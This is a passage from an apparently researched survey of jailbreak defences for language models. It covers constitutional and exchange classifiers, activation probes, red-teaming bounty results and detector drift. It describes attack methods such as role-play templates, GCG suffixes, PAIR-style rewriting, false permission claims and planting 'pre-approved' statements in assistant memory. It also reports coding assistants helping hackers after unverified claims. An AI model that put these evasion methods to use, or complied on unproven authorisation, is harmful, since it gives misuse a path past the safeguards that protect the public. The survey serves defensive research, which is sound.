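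The prompt filter scored the whole prompt. The answer filter estimated after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and could stop a reply partway through.

Anthropic first tried a prototype in its bug-bounty programme, where 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. No successful attack used many-shot jailbreaking or a well-known shared template, both of which work on models without classifiers. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

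Sharma and colleagues used a random sample of prompts from the programme to measure what each filter contributed. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own refusals, 2% with the prompt filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The 14% figure is low, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

A later version used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation required and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The low refusal rate depended partly on the narrow subject. With the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about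 1.74%.

### The public demonstration

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one question held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another, which needed substantial changes for some questions, borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

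Anthropic said the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the filters. However, a real attacker would have more than a week and no reason to report a success.

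Government testers also found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the testers' discoveries led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

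Cunningham and colleagues found that the separate filters could miss attacks whose harm was clear only from the prompt and answer together, although such attacks also tended to make the model less capable. They replaced both filters with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the prompt alone, then keeps rescoring it together with the answer as the model writes.

Checking the answer together with the prompt required no special training, because the existing prompt filter also worked well on a prompt joined to an answer. But that filter was a larger model than the old answer filter, and using it on every answer raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

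To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers and *e* is the share of exchanges escalated. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit, the total is therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, of which the cheap classifier accounts for 77%.

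The first stage of a cascade can also be more sensitive, since a false alarm there leads to a refusal only if the second classifier also flags the exchange. But the second classifier can't catch what the first one misses, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

With newer classifier models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold. Most of the remaining compute went to running a separate language model, though a small one, on every exchange.

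### Probes on the model's activations

A *linear probe* avoids running that separate model by using the activations that the protected model has already computed while processing the prompt and writing the answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

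After token *t*, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*).

The formula has the same form as Kadali and Papalexakis's classifier, but ψₜ is a long list of activations from the model's layers. The expression in brackets is a raw score, or *logit*. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results by using every layer.

A probe adds very little computation. Researchers calculated that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

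Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one false spike could stop a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over a window of *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σₖ (*W*ᵀψₜ₋ₖ + *b*), for *k* = 0 to *M* − 1.

The classifier averaged its logits over a window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, which gives a probability of harm of about 4%. The unusual token alone would give a probability above 99.9%. A run of high scores would still raise the average. Much longer windows worked less well, perhaps because they diluted short harmful passages. The live system replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so the software has to store only one number.

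Training had another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If two conversations open with the same greeting and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the greeting. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each position by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ),

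where the sum runs over all scored positions *s* and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Positions where the probe gives a low score have little weight, so it can rate the greeting as harmless without a large penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation has a large weight and is heavily penalised.

One test compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade's first stage and almost as well as the larger one from the second. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

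Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, so one could more often correct the other's errors. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which would somewhat inflate the results, but equal weights performed almost as well.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two logits:

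*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, the earlier formula gives about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the cascade without a probe. This matches the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

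### What the attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by red-teaming, or attacking them to find weaknesses. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the table, cost is relative to the separate filters, and refusals are the share of real traffic that each system refused.

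| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

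The rates fall, but they are based on very few discoveries. At the rate for separate filters, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two with the exchange classifier could easily be due to chance. The single discovery in the final system is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000 queries, above the measured rate for the separate filters. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of a decline, with eight vulnerabilities found compared with about 19 expected at the older rate.

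The tests also differed in ways that could affect the rates. For the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants the old ones with their marking schemes. They raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some of the questions. They also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Participants may have sent more queries as a result, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the system were no harder to break. The protected model also changed, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them.

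Four jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail despite the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. One did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak in the bounty programme got answers to every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. They add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

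Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions at half detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but the developer was testing its own product, and only in one domain.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025. The classifiers ran in the background, recording what they would have refused without affecting users. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. Some of those 500 may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate may be lower than 0.05%. In the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. This is a fairer comparison than Anthropic's reported 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, because the 0.38% was measured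 on a different set of conversations, with a classifier for chemical weapons only.

### Similar systems and later changes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), published by Google DeepMind in the same month, describes a similar cascade that calls a language model only when the probe is uncertain. It used the language model on less than 10% of inputs yet missed fewer harmful ones than the language model did alone. In one comparison, the cascade was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Ordinary probes struggled with long prompts, so Google DeepMind developed a new kind that handled them better. The work informed the probes it uses against cyberattack misuse, which is some evidence that the approach works outside Anthropic and for harms other than weapons.

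Cybersecurity is a harder domain in one respect, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that probes used alone are less accurate than classifiers built from language models. It replaces the linear probe with a small recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next, and reports better accuracy.

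Anthropic has also changed what happens after its classifiers flag a request. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a less capable model answers flagged requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A user whose harmless request is flagged therefore gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% system's rate, because it counts whole sessions and covers more subjects.

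Part of the increase was deliberate. Anthropic blocks many harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, a practice it calls a safety margin. It later decided that the classifier blocked too many biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, put the reduction in biology blocks at about 85%. If traffic was similar, most of the earlier blocks would have been of requests that Anthropic later chose to allow.

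A further check runs after the answer is complete. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

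Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. A jailbreak that changes how Claude answers might also change how it assesses the conversation, which is a reason to keep separate classifiers. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as an additional layer, and report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

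## How shared jailbreaks spread and how detectors are kept up to date

A detector trained on past jailbreaks loses accuracy as people move on to new ones. Researchers call this change over time in the prompts a detector receives "drift". How fast an operator has to react depends on how jailbreaks spread and how much they change as they spread.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from DAN, an early role-play template for ChatGPT. The researchers searched 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat servers and prompt-sharing websites, and identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags on their posts.

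Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, posting an average of nine each.

Shen and colleagues looked for related versions by comparing every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and found 131 groups. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. These smaller groups averaged two accounts and 42 days of activity, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger ones. A developer collecting training data would therefore find many near-copies of a few long-lived templates and very few copies of the rest.

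Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached public websites an average of 23 days later. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. An operator who monitored only public websites would have found that template more than three months after it appeared on Discord.

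Shen and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5, using questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The table gives the average share of questions that each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | 55 jailbreaks from the largest groups | 129 other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

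By November, about 71% of the popular jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The model was four times as likely to answer a prohibited question without a popular jailbreak as with one. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered.

The November version also refused to do simple arithmetic when the question was inside one of these templates. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. It presumably responded to the template, since arithmetic is harmless, but the tests could not show whether it was a separate filter or a change to the model. Reworded copies succeeded more often, which also suggests the safeguard depended partly on wording. Three of the 129 less common jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time.

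General-purpose filters had achieved much less. Adding OpenAI's moderation filter to the March version lowered the popular jailbreaks' average success rate by 9 percentage points, and two other filters lowered it by 3 and 2 points.

### Measuring drift over ten months

Piet and colleagues used some of the same prompts to measure how drift affects a detector. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

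About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues rejected most of that collection because many of its prompts were long, single-purpose role-play scenarios that could not take a different payload.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 templates from JailbreakChat. Nobody had recorded how often people used each template, so the researchers estimated its popularity from the votes on 188 archived copies of the site. They then drew ten templates for each day. Each draw had an equal chance of representing a novice, who picks a well-known template, or an experienced user, who follows the latest trend. The probability of choosing template *i* was

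*P*(*i*) = φᵢ / Σⱼ φⱼ,

where φᵢ is the template's net votes for a novice and the rate at which those votes are growing for an experienced user. Suppose one template has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice would choose the older template 75% of the time, and an experienced user would choose it 10% of the time.

The researchers gave each simulated jailbreak its own harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising a few common ones. They then trained a detector based on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

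### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Retraining a detector every week on newly labelled prompts can help keep it up to date, but paying people to label all of an operator's traffic would be far too expensive. Piet and colleagues had people label only the first month of prompts and used the detector to label the rest. Each week, the current detector classified all the new prompts. The researchers added those prompts and labels to the training data and trained a new detector, which screened the following week's prompts.

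At a 0.1% false-positive rate, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels raised the detection rate over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%. Retraining on correct human labels gave the same rate.

A detector can learn from its own answers because each newly labelled prompt also contains wording it has not trained on. Suppose a detector has learned the imitation template about the old baker, and people begin sharing a version in which the baker also runs an inn. Most of the text is familiar, so the detector labels the prompt a jailbreak, and retraining teaches it the sentences about the inn. When a later version drops the bakery and keeps the inn, the detector can still recognise it.

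Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if jailbreak templates change gradually. If people had switched from the bakery template to the inn template in one step, the detector would probably have labelled the new template harmless, and retraining would have taught it to repeat the mistake.

It also needs enough correctly labelled data to begin with. These are detection rates at a 0.3% false-positive rate:

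| Retraining | Started with one week of data | Started with one month of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Weekly, detector's own labels | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly, detector's own labels | 95.6% | – |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With a week of starting data, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining it monthly on its own labels hardly helped, because a month's drift was too much for a weak detector to label reliably. With a month of starting data, monthly retraining detected 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month of the dataset, the same as weekly retraining.

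Piet and colleagues tried to save computing time by retraining the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained, probably because detectors most often mislabel the prompts they are least sure about. Retraining a smaller model, TinyLlama, on its own labels raised detection only from 93.5% to 94.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.7%. An operator who chooses a smaller detector to save money may therefore have to spend more on labelling.

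### Testing a suspected template with other payloads

Self-labelling is poor at finding jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, which tests whether a suspected template works instead of examining its wording.

When OpenAI's moderation filter flags a model's answer as harmful, GPT-4o-mini splits the user's prompt into a template and a payload, which it does correctly about 95% of the time. The software then inserts ten known harmful requests, each concerning a different kind of harm, into the template one at a time and sends each result to the open model Mistral 7B. Mistral normally refuses all ten requests. If its answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

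Counting the kinds of harm excludes prompts written for a single purpose. Suppose a prompt is a long story about lemon cake, and the software replaces the last question with one about rye bread. The story is probably a reusable template if the subject of the answer changes with the question, but it is not one if the model keeps writing about lemon cake whatever the question is.

At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better, at 99.8%. But active monitoring did better on AutoDAN's readable prompts and the nonsense suffixes generated by a program called GCG, two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. The detection rates below cover only attempts that drew a harmful answer.

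| Unseen attack | Attempts that drew a harmful answer | Caught by the self-trained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 74% | 14% | 79% |

The test used 1,600 AutoDAN prompts with only 32 different attack strings and 1,200 GCG prompts with only 24, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if each prompt had a different string. Most misses happened because GPT-4o-mini could not separate the template from the payload when part of the text was nonsense.

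Active monitoring begins only after an answer filter has flagged an answer, so an operator could have blocked all of these answers without it. The extra steps show that the prompt contains a reusable template, which gives the operator an example for retraining the prompt filter. They also produce false alarms of their own, because Mistral sometimes answers a harmful request that contains no jailbreak and may then answer the substitutes too.

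Each method catches some jailbreaks that the other misses. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those. Piet and colleagues suggest sending the jailbreaks that active monitoring finds to analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the training data.

These results probably overstate how well either method would work today. The data are from 2023, and jailbreaks may now change faster. Each of the 76 simulated templates appears about 39 times on average, so a detector retrained every week often encountered templates it had trained on the week before. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker whose template stops working has a reason to try something quite different, and self-labelling handles sudden changes worst.

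### Noticing that an attack is new

A monitor can also warn an operator that an unfamiliar kind of attack has arrived, even if the existing detector misses many of the individual prompts. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare a stream of attack prompts with stored examples of every known kind. They use the protected model's internal representations to measure how far a new prompt *x* is from what is typical of kind *k*, and then compute

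*p*ₖ(*x*) = (1 + *m*) / (*n*ₖ + 1),

where *n*ₖ is the number of stored examples of that kind and *m* is the number that are at least as far from typical as the new prompt. If there are 99 stored examples and none is as far away, *p*ₖ is 0.01, which is evidence that the prompt is something else.

For each known kind, the monitor averages −log *p*ₖ over the last ten prompts. The average is about 1 when the prompts are of that kind, and would be 4.6 if *p*ₖ were 0.01 for every prompt. The monitor takes the lowest average, which belongs to the known kind that fits best. If this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and sends all later prompts in the stream for stricter review.

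This version detected 46% of unseen kinds of attack. Another version, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 65%. When Qian and colleagues added either one to an existing detector, it flagged 7 to 10 percentage points more of the successful jailbreaks. The method assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack, so in ordinary traffic an operator would first have to separate out the suspicious prompts, perhaps by following accounts that had already triggered other filters.

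### Updating from a few examples

An operator may need only one copy of a new jailbreak to update a detector. In 2024, *Rapid Response* tested this with six kinds of jailbreak. From one successful example of each kind, a language model wrote 1,000 variants with different harmful requests. The researchers used these variants and harmless prompts to compare five ways of updating a defence.

The best method was to train Llama Guard 2, a specialised guard model, on the variants. This reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new examples of the same six kinds, and more than 15-fold on altered versions it had not trained on. The researchers set the guard's threshold so that refusals of harmless prompts hardly increased. Regular expressions also did well on the original kinds, but their performance dropped much more than the guard's on the altered ones.

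Most of the benefit came from the variants. Averaged over both test sets, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the guard trained only on the original examples and 1.3% of the time when it also trained on the variants. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often when the strongest model wrote them than when the weakest did.

Updating a detector after a jailbreak has been used protects people only if the operator discovers the jailbreak quickly and its first few successes do little harm. *Rapid Response* acknowledges that this approach may be inadequate where one answer could directly cause serious damage. It is therefore better suited to filtering spam than to blocking help with biological weapons.

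*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that needs no retraining. Safety Context Retrieval stores harmful requests paired with refusals. When a prompt arrives, the software finds the four stored examples with the most similar embeddings and places them before the prompt, so that the model has relevant refusals to imitate. To update the defence, an operator adds examples of the new jailbreak to the store. SafeEnd, the defence against many-shot jailbreaks, also adds a refusal, but uses the same one every time.

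The store began with 50,000 plain harmful requests. The researchers then added 100 examples of each of three attacks they treated as new. The table shows average attack success rates on three open models.

| Attack treated as new | No defence | With Safety Context Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a less common language | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to change the model's rules | 53.4% | 20.4% |
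| Request inside another task | 58.3% | 9.7% |

The reductions varied widely between models. The success rate of the instruction to change the rules fell from 52% to 10% on Llama 3.1, but only from 43% to 33% on Qwen2.5. For two of the three attacks, the software almost always retrieved the right kind of example once the store contained 8 to 16 of that kind, so finding relevant examples was not usually the difficulty.

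The defended models scored about the same as before on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Those tests contain nothing resembling a harmful request, so they do not show whether the retrieved refusals make a model reject more harmless prompts. The extra work also raised the time to answer one set of questions from 49 to 81 seconds and doubled the memory required. Like SafeEnd, the method does not flag jailbreak attempts.

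The detector in *GuardrailAgent* gathers its own new examples at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. It copies prompts and responses from public jailbreak datasets, searches for new research papers and summarises the attacks they describe. This needs no human labour, but a template that circulates only on a private Discord server would not enter the collection until someone published it.

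### Updating a guard in live use

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a partly automated system since April 2026 to update the guard it sells to customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then spend eight hours generating and checking about 4,000 training examples, and the software retrains the guard in six hours. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second stage of training. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand.

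When the threat is a new form of jailbreak, the system applies that form to both harmful and harmless requests, so the guard can learn that the form alone does not make a prompt unsafe. For role-play, updating the guard this way cut the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 66.9% to 1.7%, while the share of harmful prompts it caught rose slightly, from 97.4% to 97.7%.

The guard had the opposite problem with requests for help with gambling, a kind of harm its training had not covered. It caught 42.6% of these requests at first and 98.9% after its update, while its false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. The false-positive rates were measured on harmless prompts related to each threat, so they do not show how often the guard would flag ordinary traffic.

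To find new kinds of harm, the system looks for conversations that are far from anything in the training data, and staff review any cluster of at least 30 such conversations. Ming and colleagues considered automatic detection too unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, so staff collect these techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums.

In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in less common languages, and the company's staff took over. The models that generate the training examples were weak in those languages and produced poor examples. These results come from the company's own product and mostly from its own traffic. But the final guard also had F1 scores between 92 and 97 out of 100 on three published attacks that the researchers recreated for testing and did not use in training.

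Ming and colleagues deliberately keep the human check at the start of Sangfor's process, even though removing it would make the process faster, because it makes the training data harder for an attacker to corrupt. A detector that retrains on its own labels without any review lacks that protection.

### How much misuse relies on shared jailbreaks

A well-maintained detector of shared jailbreaks is useful only to the extent that people who cause harm use those jailbreaks. The number posted online is a poor measure of this use, since many people share jailbreaks out of curiosity.

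While checking the supposedly harmless prompts in JailbreaksOverTime, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts from ordinary chatbot use, or roughly one in 365. They examined only the 1,200 or so whose answers had been flagged as harmful, so the true number may be higher. The prompts date from 2023, and a jailbreak in a chat log does not show that its author meant to harm anyone.

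More direct evidence about criminals comes from *keep going bro youve got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat-research group of the technology company Cisco. It analyses prompt logs and other files from people who used AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, for hacking, fraud and security research. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

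Cisco Talos found that people usually just said they were allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. Some said they owned the target system, while others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug-bounty project. Some also split a task into parts that looked harmless separately. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar techniques.

In one case, a user planned to send bulk email to millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user replied that the recipients were former members of his website, and the model withdrew its objection without proof, even though the names of the address lists suggested otherwise.

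Models sometimes resisted. One refused to run an attack on a live website without written authorisation. Another objected repeatedly to a user building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, but only after supplying a basic version. When a model refused another user, that user switched to one without safeguards, which did the work.

Template matching does little to catch a simple claim of permission, such as "I own this server", because the claim is short, people word it differently, and honest security testers make it too. If 95 of every 100 people who say they own a server are telling the truth, a filter that flagged the statement would be wrong 95% of the time. An operator would do better to ask for proof of ownership or check the account's earlier sessions.

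In one case, a Russian-speaking fraudster reused a statement that all targets were "pre-approved" by saving it in an assistant's persistent memory, so that it applied to every later session. The statement resembled a template but was private, so it would not be in the training data of a detector trained on public jailbreaks. The company running the assistant might still notice the same text recurring in one account.

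Cisco Talos doesn't report how often people used each approach, and the logs come from people who carelessly exposed them and may not be typical. Most of the logs concern computer security, where a user can plausibly claim to have permission. That claim would be much less convincing in a request for help with a chemical weapon, so shared jailbreaks may matter more for such requests than they did in these logs.

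## Whether jailbreaks that work on many models are easier to detect

The argument that widely used jailbreaks are easier to catch has four steps:

1. A jailbreak that people reuse keeps common features from one use to the next.
2. Sharing multiplies the copies.
3. Defenders collect the copies and train filters on them.
4. The filters catch more of the later uses.

Prompts built from the same template share most of their wording. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks, including the three templates with the most votes on JailbreakChat. The templates averaged more than 670 tokens and the questions about 15, so roughly 98% of each prompt stayed the same whatever the user asked. But other methods that people can share and reuse may produce prompts with little wording in common. One example is TAP, a program in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until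 another model answers it.

More copies give defenders more chances to notice a jailbreak. If a defender notices each use with probability *r*, the chance of noticing at least one of *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

When the chance of detecting each use, *r*, is 1%, the defender has about a 10% chance of detecting the jailbreak at least once in ten uses and more than a 99% chance in 500. This calculation assumes that detections are independent. In practice, an operator that misses a jailbreak once may keep missing it for the same reason.

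Developers do not always act on the copies of a jailbreak available to them. Chu and colleagues tested AIM, one of the three popular templates, on nine models with no outside filter. It never worked on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, but it worked for 62% of questions on GPT-4 and every question on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model tested. Adding Meta's Prompt Guard cut AIM's success rate to zero, so at least one filter could already detect a template that still worked on DeepSeek-V3.

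Retraining filters improves their detection of familiar templates, as Piet and colleagues found with weekly retraining. The argument therefore holds for jailbreaks that people copy and defenders collect. It is much weaker when applied to transfer, because although a jailbreak that works on many models is more worth sharing, defenders have no copies to learn from if nobody shares it.

A separate claim is that harder-to-detect jailbreaks also work less well. This could be true even if transfer had no effect on detection, and it needs different evidence.

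### Why the same jailbreak works on different models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurements that predict when a jailbreak transfers. They applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant reply, to 1, for a fully helpful answer to the harmful request. Angell and colleagues used the ten scores in two ways:

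strength = (1/10) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ,  success = max(*s*₁, …, *s*₁₀),

where *s*ⱼ is the score of answer *j*. If one answer scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Strength measures how reliably a jailbreak works, while success records the worst answer it drew.

They also measured how similarly two models represent text. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and took the internal representation about 80% of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If the models agree on an average of *n* neighbours out of 100, this works out as

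*n* / (200 − *n*).

Two models that agree on half of the neighbours have a similarity of 0.33.

Angell and colleagues tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another, meaning that its success there reached 0.5. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the second model was stronger on the first than a jailbreak that failed on the second. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so similarity was not necessary for transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more steadily with similarity.

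Similar models often have similar training data and safety training, which could explain the result even if similarity has no effect. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks for the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. The training may have changed other things too, but it used none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests.

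If jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways, they do not need conspicuous wording, since two models could react the same way to a persuasive paragraph of ordinary prose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares GCG, which adds nonsense suffixes, with PAIR, a program similar to TAP that writes readable prompts. When both programs made their prompts on the open model Vicuna, PAIR's transferred better to every other model tested except GPT-3.5. The thesis attributes this mainly to PAIR's use of meaning, since models trained on similar data are likely to have similar weaknesses to meaningful prompts.

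Readable prompts are also harder for some filters to detect. In Chu and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% but left PAIR's at 64%. In this case, the filter missed the jailbreaks that transferred better.

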